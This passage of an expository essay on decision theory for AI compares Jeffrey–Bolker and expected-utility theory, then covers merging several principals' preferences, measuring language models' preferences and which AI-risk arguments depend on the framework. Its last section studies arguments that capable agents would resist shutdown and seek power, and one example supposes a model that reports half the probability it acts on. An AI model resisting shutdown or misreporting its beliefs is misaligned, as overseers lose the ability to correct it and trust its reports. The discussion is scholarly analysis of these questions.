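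This proposal selects a row of the diamond table. If the utility function depends only on whether the agent receives a diamond, both kinds of diamond are worth 4. But the choice of row comes from the rule that new details don't matter in themselves, and a designer could apply the same rule to desirabilities.

Demski objects that it isn't clear which macroscopic concepts human values attach to. Someone might want beautiful things to exist even if nobody ever sees them. People also try to reconcile values expressed in different vocabularies, such as an economist's talk of individual utility and a hippie's talk of good energy. Demski suspects that people may never finish reconciling them, in which case no fixed set of entities would be enough to define a utility function. Kosoy replies that unobserved beauty is too ill-defined to serve as an example until someone explains what a "thing" is and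 what it means for one to exist. Kosoy regards reconciling vocabularies as part of how human preferences change over time, which an AI should learn by studying people instead of deriving it from a theory of rationality.

I think this exchange is really about whether human values have a stable vocabulary. Assigning values to events doesn't settle that, because events also have to be described in some vocabulary. Kosoy similarly says that Jeffrey–Bolker theory only hints at a solution until somebody specifies the language for expressing the events and how their values change with observation.

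Kosoy's other alternative is infra-Bayesian physicalism. An infra-Bayesian agent uses a set of probability distributions instead of a single one and judges each option by its lowest expected utility across the set. In the physicalist version, utility depends on which computations the universe runs and what they output. Universes with very different physics can run the same computation, so the utility function still applies after the agent changes its mind about physics.

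Kosoy acknowledges that the theory has a drawback called the monotonicity principle, under which running an additional computation can never make things worse. If a suffering mind is a computation, the agent can't prefer that the mind had never existed. This is a severe restriction for anyone who wants an AI to prevent suffering. Even so, the theory shows that an agent can keep the same utility function when its theory of physics changes.

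### Concepts that refer to nothing

An agent who learns that diamonds come in two kinds still has diamonds to value, but other discoveries remove the thing that the agent valued. Steele and Stefánsson mention a believer in homeopathy who learns that it has no physical effect and drops it from the list of treatments instead of splitting it into kinds. They leave such cases for future work.

Suppose a medical AI values restoring a patient's "vital force" at 10 and everything else at 0. At first it thinks a treatment has a 50% chance of doing this, so the treatment is worth 5. As it learns more biology, the probability falls to 1%, and the treatment is worth 0.1. Once the AI is certain that there is no vital force, restoring it has probability zero, so its value is undefined in Bolker's theory. A utility function can still assign it 10, but the AI is certain it will never happen. Under both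 theories the AI loses interest in treating patients, although the people who gave it this goal presumably wanted patients to recover. The averaging formula can't transfer the 10 to recovery, since it only relates the value of an event to the values of its parts.

Defining utility over macroscopic concepts doesn't help here either, because the concept that failed is macroscopic. De Blanc's translation comes closer, since the corridor of four squares in his example didn't exist either. Applied to medicine, his method would match "vital force restored" to the states in the new model that are most similar in how they respond to the AI's actions and in what the AI observes. Recovery might be the best match. But a patient who has recovered and one made lively by a stimulant may produce the same sensor readings and respond in the same way to everything the AI does. The translation would then have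 no basis for giving them different utilities.

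## Combining the preferences of several people or agents

Many AI systems act for several people at once, such as a family, a company or two governments. These people may disagree about both the facts and what they want. If desirabilities were easier to merge than utilities, a designer would have a practical reason to prefer Jeffrey–Bolker theory.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The classic result about merging preferences comes from the economist Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. Suppose that each person and society as a whole maximize expected utility. Suppose also that society satisfies the Pareto principle, which requires it to be indifferent between two options if everybody is, and to prefer the first if somebody does and nobody prefers the second. Then society's utility function is a weighted sum of the individual ones.

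Suppose a robot cooks for Ann and Ben. Burnt toast is worth 0 to all three. Fish is worth 1 to Ann and 0 to Ben, and lentils are worth 0 to Ann and 1 to Ben. The robot's utilities are w1 for fish and w2 for lentils. How much should it value a stew that is worth 0.5 to Ann and 0.3 to Ben?

A lottery with a 50% chance of fish, a 30% chance of lentils and a 20% chance of toast is worth 0.5 to Ann and 0.3 to Ben, the same as the stew. Both are therefore indifferent between the lottery and the stew, so the robot must be too. The lottery's expected utility for the robot is 0.5 × w1 + 0.3 × w2, so this is also the stew's utility for the robot. With small changes, the argument covers every other dish.

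The theorem doesn't determine the weights, which express how much the robot cares about each person. Harsanyi thought the theorem supported utilitarianism, but Broome says this claim may be an overstatement. The proof relies on lotteries whose chances everybody accepts, and Jeffrey–Bolker theory doesn't require agents to rank such lotteries.

### The theorem without lotteries

Broome tried to prove the theorem in Jeffrey–Bolker theory. One of his reasons was that people who dislike Harsanyi's conclusion have a way to avoid it. They can apply the Pareto principle only to final outcomes, on the grounds that preferences about uncertain prospects depend on people's beliefs, which society need not share. This requires outcomes whose value doesn't depend on beliefs, and Broome points out that an atomless algebra contains none. (The utility function constructed earlier partly restores this option,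 because it ranks worlds outside the algebra.)

He gets a partial result from the weak assumption that, for each person, some event matters to that person and to nobody else. If the certain event has the value 0 for everyone, society's P × V is then a weighted sum of the individuals' P × V. But to get desirabilities we have to divide by probabilities, and the assumptions so far don't make society's probabilities agree with anyone's.

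One of Broome's counterexamples shows what can happen. In this version, a town may get a library, a pool, both or neither. Ann cares only about the library and Ben only about the pool. An AI adviser has its own probabilities. (As usual, irrelevant coin tosses split every event without end.)

| The town gets | P, Ann and Ben | V, Ann | V, Ben | P, adviser | V, adviser |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
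| neither | 1/4 | −1 | −1 | 1/4 | −1 |
| only the pool | 1/4 | −1 | 1 | 1/8 | 0 |
| only the library | 1/4 | 1 | −1 | 3/8 | 0 |
| both | 1/4 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 | 1 |
| a library, perhaps with a pool | 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 5/8 | 2/5 |
| a pool, perhaps with a library | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 3/8 | 2/3 |

Ann and Ben agree on every probability. The adviser disagrees with both, yet it never overrules a preference they share. Its values are not a weighted sum of theirs, because it ranks "only the pool" and "only the library" equally, which would require equal weights, but ranks "a pool" above "a library", which would require giving Ben more weight.

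Broome excludes such cases with two further assumptions. The first is that for every event and every person, some other event is exactly as good for that person but makes no difference to anybody else. He calls this very demanding. Most people regard a nuclear war as terrible, so for each of them there would have to be another event that is equally terrible for that person but leaves everyone else indifferent. The second assumption is that everybody's desirabilities are unbounded above and below, which he thinks would be a large coincidence. Given both assumptions, all the probabilities must agree and Harsanyi's conclusion follows. Neither assumption is enough alone, and Broome doubts that any weaker conditions would be simple and general enough to be interesting.

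He had expected the proof to be easier in this theory, since each ranking fits many value functions and some of them might add up. He came to suspect that Harsanyi's conclusion follows in the other theories partly because they require society to respect agreement about gambles, including impossible ones. Suppose, for example, that the council offers a lottery with stated even chances of "both" and "only the library". The lottery is worth 1 to Ann and 0 to Ben, the same as the event "a library, perhaps with a pool". But the adviser values the lottery at 1/2 and the event at 2/5, so the adviser now violates the Pareto principle.

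Broome concludes that we should treat the theorem with caution. He has more faith in a version about what is good for people rather than what they prefer, because it uses the same probabilities for everybody from the start. His caution matters less for an AI that will face real lotteries with chances everyone agrees on, because respecting agreement about those lotteries doesn't require anyone to imagine anything impossible.

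### When people's beliefs differ

Differing beliefs also make it hard to combine preferences in Savage's theory. Suppose Ann gives rain a probability of 0.8 and Ben gives it 0.2. If the robot respects their shared preferences among acts, its value for an act must be a weighted sum of their expected utilities. With equal weights, Ann's tastes count four times as much as Ben's for prizes delivered in the rain, and a quarter as much for prizes delivered in dry weather. But Savage requires the robot to use the same utility function for prizes in both cases.

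In *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation* (1995), Mongin proved that this conflict generally leads to dictatorship. His *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts* examines the case of two people in Anscombe and Aumann's theory. If both their probabilities and their utilities differ, society can respect their shared strict preferences only by adopting one person's probabilities and utilities. If society must also side with one person whenever the other is indifferent, even dictatorship fails. Letting utility depend on the state removes the contradiction, but preferences then no longer determine society's probabilities, a drawback Mongin thinks outweighs the benefit.

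Allowing people to be unsure of their probabilities doesn't solve the problem either. Nakamura (2025), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, models people who regard some probability distributions as more plausible than others. In this model, a planner who follows the Pareto principle must ignore somebody unless everyone shares a most plausible distribution. According to *Axiomatic Bayesian Utilitarianism* (Bradley 2003), society's values in Jeffrey–Bolker theory are a weighted sum of individual values exactly when the individuals' probabilities are identical.

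### A machine with two owners

Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, asks what policy two players with different beliefs should choose for a machine they share. In his example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each of them values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Alice is 90% sure the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90% sure it will look green.

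We could try to merge Alice and Bob by averaging their beliefs and their utilities separately. The merged agent thinks red and green equally likely and values the three possible divisions at 15, 20 and 15, so it always halves the cake, which gives Alice and Bob 20 each. But both would prefer a robot that gives Alice the whole cake if it looks red and Bob the whole cake if it looks green, because each would then expect 0.9 × 30 = 27. Different weights don't help, because the merged agent's utility doesn't depend on the colour and so the agent has no reason to check the colour. Critch proves that a robot also falls short if it uses each player's own beliefs to calculate that player's expected utility but keeps the weights fixed.

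A policy is Pareto optimal in his sense if no other policy is better for both players. He proves that a machine following such a policy must use each player's own beliefs to evaluate that player's interests, and must multiply each player's weight by the probability that player gave to what the machine has observed. If the weights start equal, Alice's is 0.9 and Bob's is 0.1 after the robot sees red. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, halving it scores 20, and giving it to Bob scores 3. If the players have the same beliefs, the weights don't change and the rule reduces to Harsanyi's formula.

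### Adding the arrows

Demski suggested that the arrows used earlier to picture events might make merging easier. For each event, we would add the agents' arrows (P, P × V). He believed this would work but said he hadn't gone through the details. The sums satisfy the averaging formula but don't always preserve shared preferences, as the following two options show.

| | P(A) | V(A) | P × V for A | P(B) | V(B) | P × V for B |
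| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent 1 | 0.01 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 9 | 4.5 |
| Agent 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 0.51 | about 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.51 | about 8.8 | 4.5 |

Both agents prefer A, but the sum gives B a much higher value. The sum's value for each option is the average of the agents' values, weighted by how probable each agent thought that option was. Its value for A therefore comes almost entirely from agent 2, whose values are low, and its value for B from agent 1, whose values are high. When the walker evaluated taking her umbrella on her own, the probability of taking it cancelled out, but these probabilities don't cancel when two agents are combined.

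Rescaling the agents' values doesn't solve the problem. Subtracting 9 from all of agent 1's values leaves its preferences unchanged, and the sum then ranks A and B correctly, with values of 1 and 0. But the same adjustment can spoil other comparisons. Suppose agent 1 gives option C a probability of 0.4 and a value of 1, and option D a probability of 0.01 and a value of 0. Agent 2 gives C a probability of 0.01 and a value of 10, and D a probability of 0.4 and a value of 9. Both agents prefer C. To rank A above B, we must lower agent 1's values by about 8 or more, but to rank C above D, we must raise them by about 8 or more. No single shift does both, and changing the unit as well doesn't help.

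The failure disappears if the agents agree on each option's probability. Suppose both give A a probability of 0.2 and B a probability of 0.3. The probabilities cancel again, and the combined desirability is (10 + 1)/2 = 5.5 for A and (9 + 0)/2 = 4.5 for B. A plain average like this cannot reverse a preference that both agents share, even if they disagree about everything else.

Such agreement is sufficient but not always necessary. In another of Broome's examples, two people have different probabilities, and society's arrows are the averages of their arrows. Society still respects every preference they share, because the two always agree on whether an event is better or worse than a particular benchmark.

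In Critch's problem, the players disagree about what the machine will see, but both know its policy, so they agree on the relevant probabilities, which are those of each action given what the machine has seen. Adding their arrows then gives the same scores as Critch's rule, which are 27, 20 and 3 after red. Demski's suggestion therefore works for choosing the actions of a machine whose policy both players know, but not for ranking events in general.

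The sceptic can get the same result with utility over outcomes. In his proof, Critch imagines a hidden coin that determines whose beliefs are true and whose utilities count. If each outcome specifies how the coin landed as well as everything else that happens, the machine maximizes the expectation of an ordinary utility function.

The underlying difficulty, that people's beliefs differ, arises in both frameworks. Jeffrey–Bolker theory also assigns probabilities to the options themselves, so people can disagree about those too. Savage's acts have no probabilities, so the mistake about A and B can't occur in his theory.

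### What several principals should want

An AI's principals are the people it acts for. A designer who merges their values by adding arrows should use the same probability of each option for every principal. Otherwise, a principal's guess about what the AI will do changes how much that principal's values count, and principals could gain influence over particular options by claiming to expect them. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026), a survey of alignment research, describes strategic reporting as a general problem when several parties shape a model. Critch lists honest reporting among the problems that his method leaves open.

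Critch's rule can also be harsh. If the robot sees ten red cakes in a row, and both players treat the colours as independent, Alice's weight grows to about 3.5 billion times Bob's. From then on the robot practically ignores Bob, who accepted the arrangement because he expected green.

It is also debatable whether an AI should respect agreement of this kind. Alice and Bob both like the bet on the colour only because they disagree about the sensors. If the chance of red is q, Alice can expect 30q and Bob 30(1 − q). These add up to 30, but halving the cake gives them 40 in total, so no value of q makes the bet at least as good as halving for both. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, argues that agreement based on conflicting reasons should not bind a social observer. On that view, a robot that halves the cake makes no mistake.

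Critch, by contrast, wants rival parties, including states, to share one AI instead of building competing ones, and each party will judge the deal by its own beliefs. An AI that exists because of such a deal has a reason to honour the bet, but an impartial adviser to Alice and Bob could reasonably recommend halving the cake.

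## Interpreting the measured preferences of language models

Nobody specifies P and V, or u, for a large language model such as GPT or Claude. Whatever preferences it has come from training, and researchers must infer them from what it writes. They usually ask the model to choose between short descriptions, then fit a number to each description and call it a utility. But a short description leaves most of the world unspecified, so these numbers are closer to desirabilities. Reading them as utilities of outcomes can make a model appear to dislike something it values.

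### From choices to numbers

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 descriptions, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and asked 23 models to choose between two at a time. For most experiments, they asked each question ten times. They also swapped the order of the options, because some models always pick the same letter when they have no clear preference.

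Five hundred descriptions make 124,750 pairs. The researchers asked about only some of these, concentrating on pairs whose values seemed close. They then fitted a Thurstonian model, which supposes that the value of each description x varies randomly from one answer to the next, around a mean μ(x) and with a variance σ²(x). The chance of choosing x over y is

Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

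where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. For example, if "You receive a kayak" has a mean of 1, "You receive a horse" has a mean of 0 and each has a variance of 0.5, a language model should choose the kayak 84% of the time. The mean is the fitted utility.

Larger models gave more consistent answers. In the largest ones, fewer than 1% of random triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. The fitted utilities also predicted choices on pairs left out of the fit more accurately for larger models than for smaller ones. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

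### The fire station

According to the prompt, the two options "describe observations about the state of the world", and the models must choose which "implied state of the world" they would prefer. Taken literally, this means the choice depends on what each observation suggests about everything else. Desirability depends on this too, since V(A) is the expected utility given that A is true.

Suppose a model values a second fire station in a town at 2, whatever else is true, and values a rise in fires at −6. Towns tend to open fire stations when they need them, so the model thinks the chance of a rise in fires is 0.5 if the town opens the station and 0.1 if it doesn't. The news that the town opens the station is then worth 2 − 0.5 × 6 = −1, and the news that it doesn't is worth −0.1 × 6 = −0.6. In a survey, the model would prefer the town without the station.

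But the model would build the station if the decision were its own, because building it does not cause fires. If the chance of rising fires is fixed at q, the causal expectation of building is 2 − 6q and that of not building is −6q, so building is better by 2 whatever q is. An evidential decision-maker would usually build too, because its own decision, unlike news from an unfamiliar town, gives it little new evidence about fires.

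Expected-utility theory can represent all this with four worlds and a conditional expectation. Treating "the town opens a second fire station" as one of the worlds is a mistake, and most of these studies make it easier to commit by calling each description an outcome.

A survey can separate the two readings by adding the same information to both descriptions.

| Both descriptions add | Value with the station | Value without it | Difference |
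| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| nothing | −1 | −0.6 | −0.4 |
| fires are rising | −4 | −6 | 2 |
| fires are not rising | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| a lottery decided which towns got a station | 0.8 | −1.2 | 2 |

The last row is based on the assumption that fires are rising in 20% of towns overall. If the model disliked fire stations, valuing one at −0.4 in every world, and saw no connection between them and fires, the difference would be −0.4 in every row. The lottery is useful when researchers don't know what a description might be evidence for, because it removes the connection without their having to identify it. Researchers could also ask the model how likely rising fires are in each case, or ask it to decide as a member of the town council.

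The same ambiguity affects the most widely quoted result in *Utility Engineering*, that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives from the United States for one from Japan. The prompts described people saved from terminal illness. One critic reran part of the experiment with descriptions that also said that the other group died. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini then showed much weaker preferences between nationalities and between religions.

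The study's first author replied that the prompts were meant to compare the states of the world that each piece of news implied. The author added that people die of terminal illness everywhere, so learning that some people in a country have it shouldn't change a model's view of that country. This is a fair point about illness, but it doesn't explain why the new wording made such a difference. The author also reported that the ratios move much closer to one when models reason before answering. These changes suggest that the original ratio is a poor guide to what GPT-4o would do with real lives at stake, though they don't show how much of that ratio came from the model reading the descriptions as news.

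The way the researchers calculated the ratio also magnifies small differences. They fitted a curve U(N) = a ln N + b to the utility of saving N people from each country. If two curves have the same slope a, a gap of 2.3a in height becomes a ratio of ten to one, because ln 10 is about 2.3. When a is small, a slight tendency to favour one description over another is enough to produce that ratio.

### The averaging test

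If the fitted numbers are desirabilities, they should satisfy averaging. Suppose a model is told it will receive exactly one gift, and it prefers a kayak to a horse. "The gift is a kayak or a horse" should then rank between the two. "You receive a kayak or a horse" might suggest that the model can choose, and a choice is worth about as much as the better gift. A survey should therefore state that somebody else has already picked the gift.

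If a model clearly failed a test of averaging, that would count against both theories, because every expected-utility maximizer has desirabilities that obey averaging. For the same reason, passing the test cannot favour one theory over the other. Passing shows only a limited kind of coherence, since even the agent that weighted cubed differences would pass, and no probabilities and utilities can represent that agent's preferences.

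A stricter version of the test uses the numerical values the model assigns. If the kayak is worth 4, the horse 1 and "a kayak or a horse" 3, the model's probability for the kayak must be twice its probability for the horse, since (2 × 4 + 1)/3 = 3. Repeating this with many gifts and combinations shows whether a single set of probabilities accounts for all the values. The agent with the cubes would fail, but an expected-utility maximizer and a Jeffrey–Bolker agent would both pass.

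Mazeika and colleagues ran something close to this stricter test with what they call implicit lotteries. One example was "A Democrat wins the U.S. presidency in 2028", which amounts to "candidate A wins, or candidate B wins" and so on. They compared its fitted utility with the probability-weighted average of the utilities of each candidate winning. The discrepancy tended to be smaller for models that scored higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge (correlation −0.68).

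This is encouraging evidence of coherence, but it doesn't settle whether the models satisfy averaging. The value of "a Democrat wins" can slightly exceed that of the best candidate even if the discrepancy is small, or lie between the values of the worst and best candidates even if the discrepancy is large. The result also depends on which probabilities the researchers used for the candidates and on whether their list covered everyone who might win.

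Bolker's transformation limits what a researcher can learn about beliefs from the stricter test. The two tenants waiting for news of their rent would both pass it, but the neutral tenant's values imply that a fall is half as likely as no change, and the cautious tenant's that it is three quarters as likely. To choose between these ratios, the researcher must know which scale is right.

The Thurstonian scale doesn't by itself show that the fitted numbers are expected utilities, because its unit comes from how much a model's answers vary. A gap of 1 between two descriptions indicates how reliably the model chooses one over the other, which may differ from how strongly it prefers that one. Mazeika and colleagues test this with ordinary lotteries, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing. The larger the model, the closer the fitted utility of a lottery came to the probability-weighted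 average of its prizes' utilities. If a model uses the stated probabilities, a close match supports treating the fitted numbers as expected utilities and narrows the range of probabilities that fit the model's ranking.

### Do the choices fit one ranking?

Both theories require an agent to have a consistent ranking, and later studies have found more inconsistency than *Utility Engineering* did. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) took 100 of the descriptions and wrote three better and three worse versions of each. One set ranges from a human feeling a faint flicker of contentment for ten minutes to a human feeling happier than ever before. They compared all seven versions with each of 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times per pair. A coherent model should choose a better version over a given alternative at least as often as it chooses a worse version over that alternative.

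When models compared two versions of the same description directly, they chose the better one 97.3% of the time. But when they compared each of the seven versions with a fixed alternative, the rate at which they chose the description rose or stayed level with every improvement in only 59.5% of cases. In an example from *Incoherent Values?*, the model GLM-4.5 Hybrid became less likely to choose human happiness over saving one alligator at two of the steps that increased the happiness.

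This measure is strict, since one small dip among the seven versions counts as a failure, so a model that was nearly indifferent among the versions would fail often. The models still responded to the improvements. Given one case in which the model chose the description and one in which it didn't, a rule based on the description's quality ranked the first case higher about 92% of the time, compared with 66% when the researchers shuffled the seven versions. The models' preferences therefore mostly follow the improvements, but too unevenly to support precise comparisons.

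Larger models were not reliably more coherent, either. GPT-5.4 Mini passed more often than the full-size GPT-5.4, whether or not the models reasoned before answering. Reasoning helped more, raising the full-size model's score from 41% to 59% and the score of Nano, the smallest version, from 25% to 58%. Ajayi and colleagues found the lowest scores for descriptions about religion and personal freedom, and suggest that models may reproduce the disagreements in their training data.

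Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) suppose, in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, that a model has several consistent rankings and draws on one each time it answers. They asked seven models to compare jokes, people to sacrifice in a traffic accident, city populations and the half-lives of atoms. A mixture of rankings often predicted the answers better than a single noisy ranking. If they are right, a fitted utility may average over rankings that would lead to quite different answers, while each answer a user sees comes from only one.

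Part of their case against a single ranking is too strong. They test a condition called strong stochastic transitivity. If a language model chooses A over B and B over C at least half the time, the condition requires it to choose A over C at least as often as it makes either of those choices. They treat this as a consequence of every statistical model that gives each item one score plus random noise, including the Thurstonian one, but it follows only if the noise is the same for every item, and Mazeika and colleagues let the variance differ. Suppose A, B and C have means of 2, 1 and 0 and variances of 0.05, 0.05 and 3.95. The Thurstonian formula then gives 99.9% for A over B, 69% for B over C and only 84% for A over C, which violates the condition even though there is a single ranking.

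Chawla and colleagues also found that GPT-OSS 20B usually sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman over the athlete. This is harder to explain away than their other evidence, because no Thurstonian model can produce a cycle of majority choices. Still, several rankings need not mean several sets of values. About three rankings were needed to account for each of DeepSeek-R1 14B's and Qwen 2.5 14B's answers about city populations, where only one ranking is correct. Some of the apparent variety in models' values may therefore be confusion.

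Cyclic preferences are still incoherent when descriptions are interpreted as news, because desirabilities also put all events in one order. But a coherent agent's answers can appear cyclic if it takes each question to mean that only one of the two options happens. "A without B" and "A without C" are different events, so three comparisons among A, B and C then involve six events. The agent can coherently prefer "A without B" to "B without A", "B without C" to "C without B", and "C without A" to "A without C". A survey can prevent this by stating in every description whether each of A, B and C happens.

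A utility function that fits a model's stated choices well may still not predict its other behaviour. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model does the same task twice. The model is promised something with a high fitted utility if it succeeds in one case, and something with a low one in the other. Judges then compare the work without knowing which is which. Every fit predicted held-out choices with at least 85% accuracy, but the paper reports that the utilities did not reliably predict the models' effort. The models may not have believed the promises, or may already have been working as well as they could.

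Many AI agents use a language model to estimate a person's preferences, such as how much a traveller would pay for a shorter flight. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) tests six models on such estimates for flights, apartments and hotels, and reports large inconsistencies that no single utility function could reproduce. This result concerns the models' judgements about people, so it is not evidence about what the models themselves prefer.

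### Do stated beliefs fit the choices?

Several pairs of P and V can fit one ranking, which limits some of these inferences more than others. Whether a model's preferences contain a cycle doesn't depend on which pair is used. Neither does an exchange rate, to the extent that it records the model's indifference between two descriptions, because events ranked as equally good are equally good under every pair. But a ranking of events alone cannot show how likely a model thinks something is, or whether it minds a loss more than it would welcome a gain. One remedy is to ask about beliefs separately from preferences, since Joyce's representation theorem treats them as separate inputs.

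However, a model's stated probabilities might have nothing to do with its decisions. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, using diagnosis tasks from four areas of medicine. They gave a model information about a patient and asked for the probability of a disease. In a separate conversation, they gave it the same information and asked it to choose an action. They then checked whether, after accounting for the stated probability, the action helped predict who had the disease.

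Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% probability of having a disease and treats 40 of them. If 18 of the 40 have the disease (45%), but only 12 of the other 60 do (20%), its decisions contain information that its stated probabilities leave out. Yamin and colleagues found discrepancies of this kind, but they were small in the strongest models. In a second test, they checked whether actions shift in a consistent direction as the stated probability rises.

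Neither test assumes a particular utility function, but both assume that utility depends only on the action and on whether the patient is ill. Without that restriction, any behaviour would fit any beliefs. Suppose a model treats children more readily than adults at the same stated probability because it cares more about them, and that children with that stated probability happen to be ill more often. On the test, this difference in values would look like hidden knowledge of the disease. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that no observation could separate the two explanations, and they choose to count such differences as beliefs, which is the same kind of convention that gives Savage's theory a unique probability.

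Passing both tests doesn't establish that the stated probabilities are the ones the model acts on. A model could always report half the probability it uses, and treat patients when the probability it uses is at least 40%. It would pass because its reports would contain all the relevant information and rise as treatment became more likely. But an observer who believed the reports would think the model treats patients at 20%. A 40% threshold implies that the model counts the good of treating a sick patient as 1.5 times the harm of treating a healthy one, while a 20% threshold implies four times. The observer would therefore misjudge the model's values as well as its beliefs.

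In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) proposes to make such checks systematic by taking them from representation theorems. A theorem that gives necessary and sufficient conditions for a finite set of answers provides a complete test of those answers, and no human has to label any of them correct. In the simplest case, a model assigns probability 0.6 to "it rains" and 0.5 to "it doesn't rain". Somebody can then bet against both at those prices and make a sure profit of 0.05 per unit staked. The largest sure profit measures how incoherent the answers are, and training could penalize it. Andrews suggests similar measures for choices within a budget and for investments whose returns depend on an uncertain event.

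These checks include gambles, so the third tests subjective expected utility more directly than a ranking of events could. Researchers can check desirabilities in a similar way if they also ask the model for its probabilities. Each preference between events then becomes a linear inequality in the unknown utilities of the worlds, and a standard algorithm can determine whether any utilities satisfy them all. Without those probabilities, the inequalities contain products of unknown utilities and unknown probabilities, which makes the problem harder.

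Andrews recommends giving a model a fixed role for each batch of questions, since the answers it gives as a weather forecaster may differ from those it gives in another role. The proposal does not determine which objective the model ends up with. A model with terrible values can pass every check, and so can two models with different beliefs and values.

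## Which claims about AI depend on the framework

Researchers often use decision theory to argue for conclusions about AI, for example that most capable agents will resist shutdown. One way to test whether such an argument depends on the framework is to check whether it needs only the value of each action open to the agent. If so, it is independent of the framework, because the expected utility given an action and the desirability of that action are the same number. If it also needs the utility of a single world, a particular list of outcomes, or a part of the program that stores the utility function u, it depends on the framework.

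The test applies to arguments rather than their conclusions. If an argument fails, its conclusion may still be true of some AI systems, because a designer can build a program that scores whole worlds.

### Survival, resources and exploitable preferences

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different goals will find the same means useful, such as staying in operation or acquiring resources. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, derives a version of it by comparing the plans that each action leaves open. An agent that stays on can usually get the same result as shutdown by choosing to do nothing, and it may also have better plans. Its best plan is therefore worth at least as much as shutdown, whatever its goals are. Similarly, free information can't make the agent's best plan worse, since the agent can always ignore it.

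Tarsney's argument passes the test. Tarsney states it for utilities on a finite set of outcomes, but it needs only an agent that values a situation by the best plan available there. In Jeffrey–Bolker theory, this is an assumption about how the agent predicts its own behaviour, because the desirability of staying on is an average over what the agent may do afterwards. Suppose shutdown is worth 4, and staying on makes possible a plan worth 10 and a blunder worth 0. An agent certain that it will choose the good plan values staying on at 10, while an agent that thinks it has a 70% chance of blundering values it at 3 and prefers shutdown. An expected-utility maximizer with the same doubts about itself gets the same numbers. Tarsney rules out such doubts by assuming that agents are certain they will go on maximizing the same utility function.

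A stronger claim is that *most* goals favour staying on. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved theorems of this kind in 2021 by counting the ways of reassigning rewards among states. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that the count depends on how finely we divide the states. In a simplified version of the setting, shutdown is a single final state, and an agent that stays on can reach any one of three others. If every ranking of the four states is equally likely, shutdown ranks first a quarter of the time. If we replace shutdown with "Dreamland", a set of nine states that the agent can never leave, where it does something harmless such as counting sheep, the best of the twelve states is in Dreamland three quarters of the time.

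Thorstad thinks a sophisticated agent would probably see that the Dreamland states are much alike and value them similarly, but this answer relies on how similar the states are, not on how many there are. The counting argument fails the test because it needs a particular list of outcomes. An atomless algebra has no final list, and expected-utility theory gives no reason to treat the items on any list alike. Evidence that training tends to produce goals spread evenly over one list might justify using it, but that would be an empirical finding about training.

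Even the argument that passes the test leaves open how far an agent would go to gain power. Thorstad points out that money would serve many of his goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank all of an agent's options without information about the agent's goals. He expects the argument to predict more about agents that have a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power.

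The claim that exploitable preferences are costly also does not depend on the framework. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay $1 for any swap it prefers. If it starts with A, it pays to swap A for C, C for B and B for A, and ends up with A again, $3 poorer. The argument uses only the agent's choices between pairs of options.

People often argue that competition will turn capable agents into expected-utility maximizers. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, considers this plausible as a selection effect, while Tarsney is sceptical. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that an agent can be rational without obeying expected-utility theory, and that designers could build tools whose preferences are coherent only locally and fit no single utility function. Their objection also applies to Jeffrey–Bolker theory, since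 Bolker's ordering axiom likewise requires that the agent can compare everything.

### Claims about what is inside the agent

One claim that does depend on the framework is that a capable agent must contain a component that takes a description of a world and returns a number. Demski gives the reasoning behind it: the agent acts as if it maximized the expectation of u, and to do this it has to use u in its calculations.

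The first step concerns the values of actions, but the other two do not follow from it. A representation theorem proves that a suitable function exists, but no part of the program may ever calculate it. A program that stores values for its own concepts and adjusts them as it learns can choose the same actions without scoring any worlds. The related claim that an agent's values must be computable on worlds fails for the same reason, as the example of the button that somebody can put off pressing forever showed.

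Mistakenly assuming that every capable agent contains a utility function over worlds could misdirect research. *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* points out that if worlds are arrangements of quarks and the agent cares about beauty, the function has to include a beauty detector that works on quarks. Researchers who assume such a function exists will try to specify the detector, while others can ask how an agent comes to value beauty as one of its own concepts.

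A third claim is that we can separate an agent's beliefs from its values by watching what it chooses. Levine describes a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt that comes close to supporting it. Suppose an AI chooses between two treatments and cares only about curing the patient. It believes that treatment 2 cures 40% of all patients, and that treatment 1 works only for patients with a certain gene. Experimenters vary the proportion of patients with the gene, tell the AI each new proportion, and find that it switches to treatment 1 when the proportion passes 50%. At 50%, the AI must expect both treatments to have the same cure rate, so it must believe that treatment 1 cures 0.4/0.5 = 80% of patients with the gene. If the AI's choices are nearly optimal under a wide range of such changes, the experimenters can repeat this procedure to recover its whole causal model of whatever affects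 its utility.

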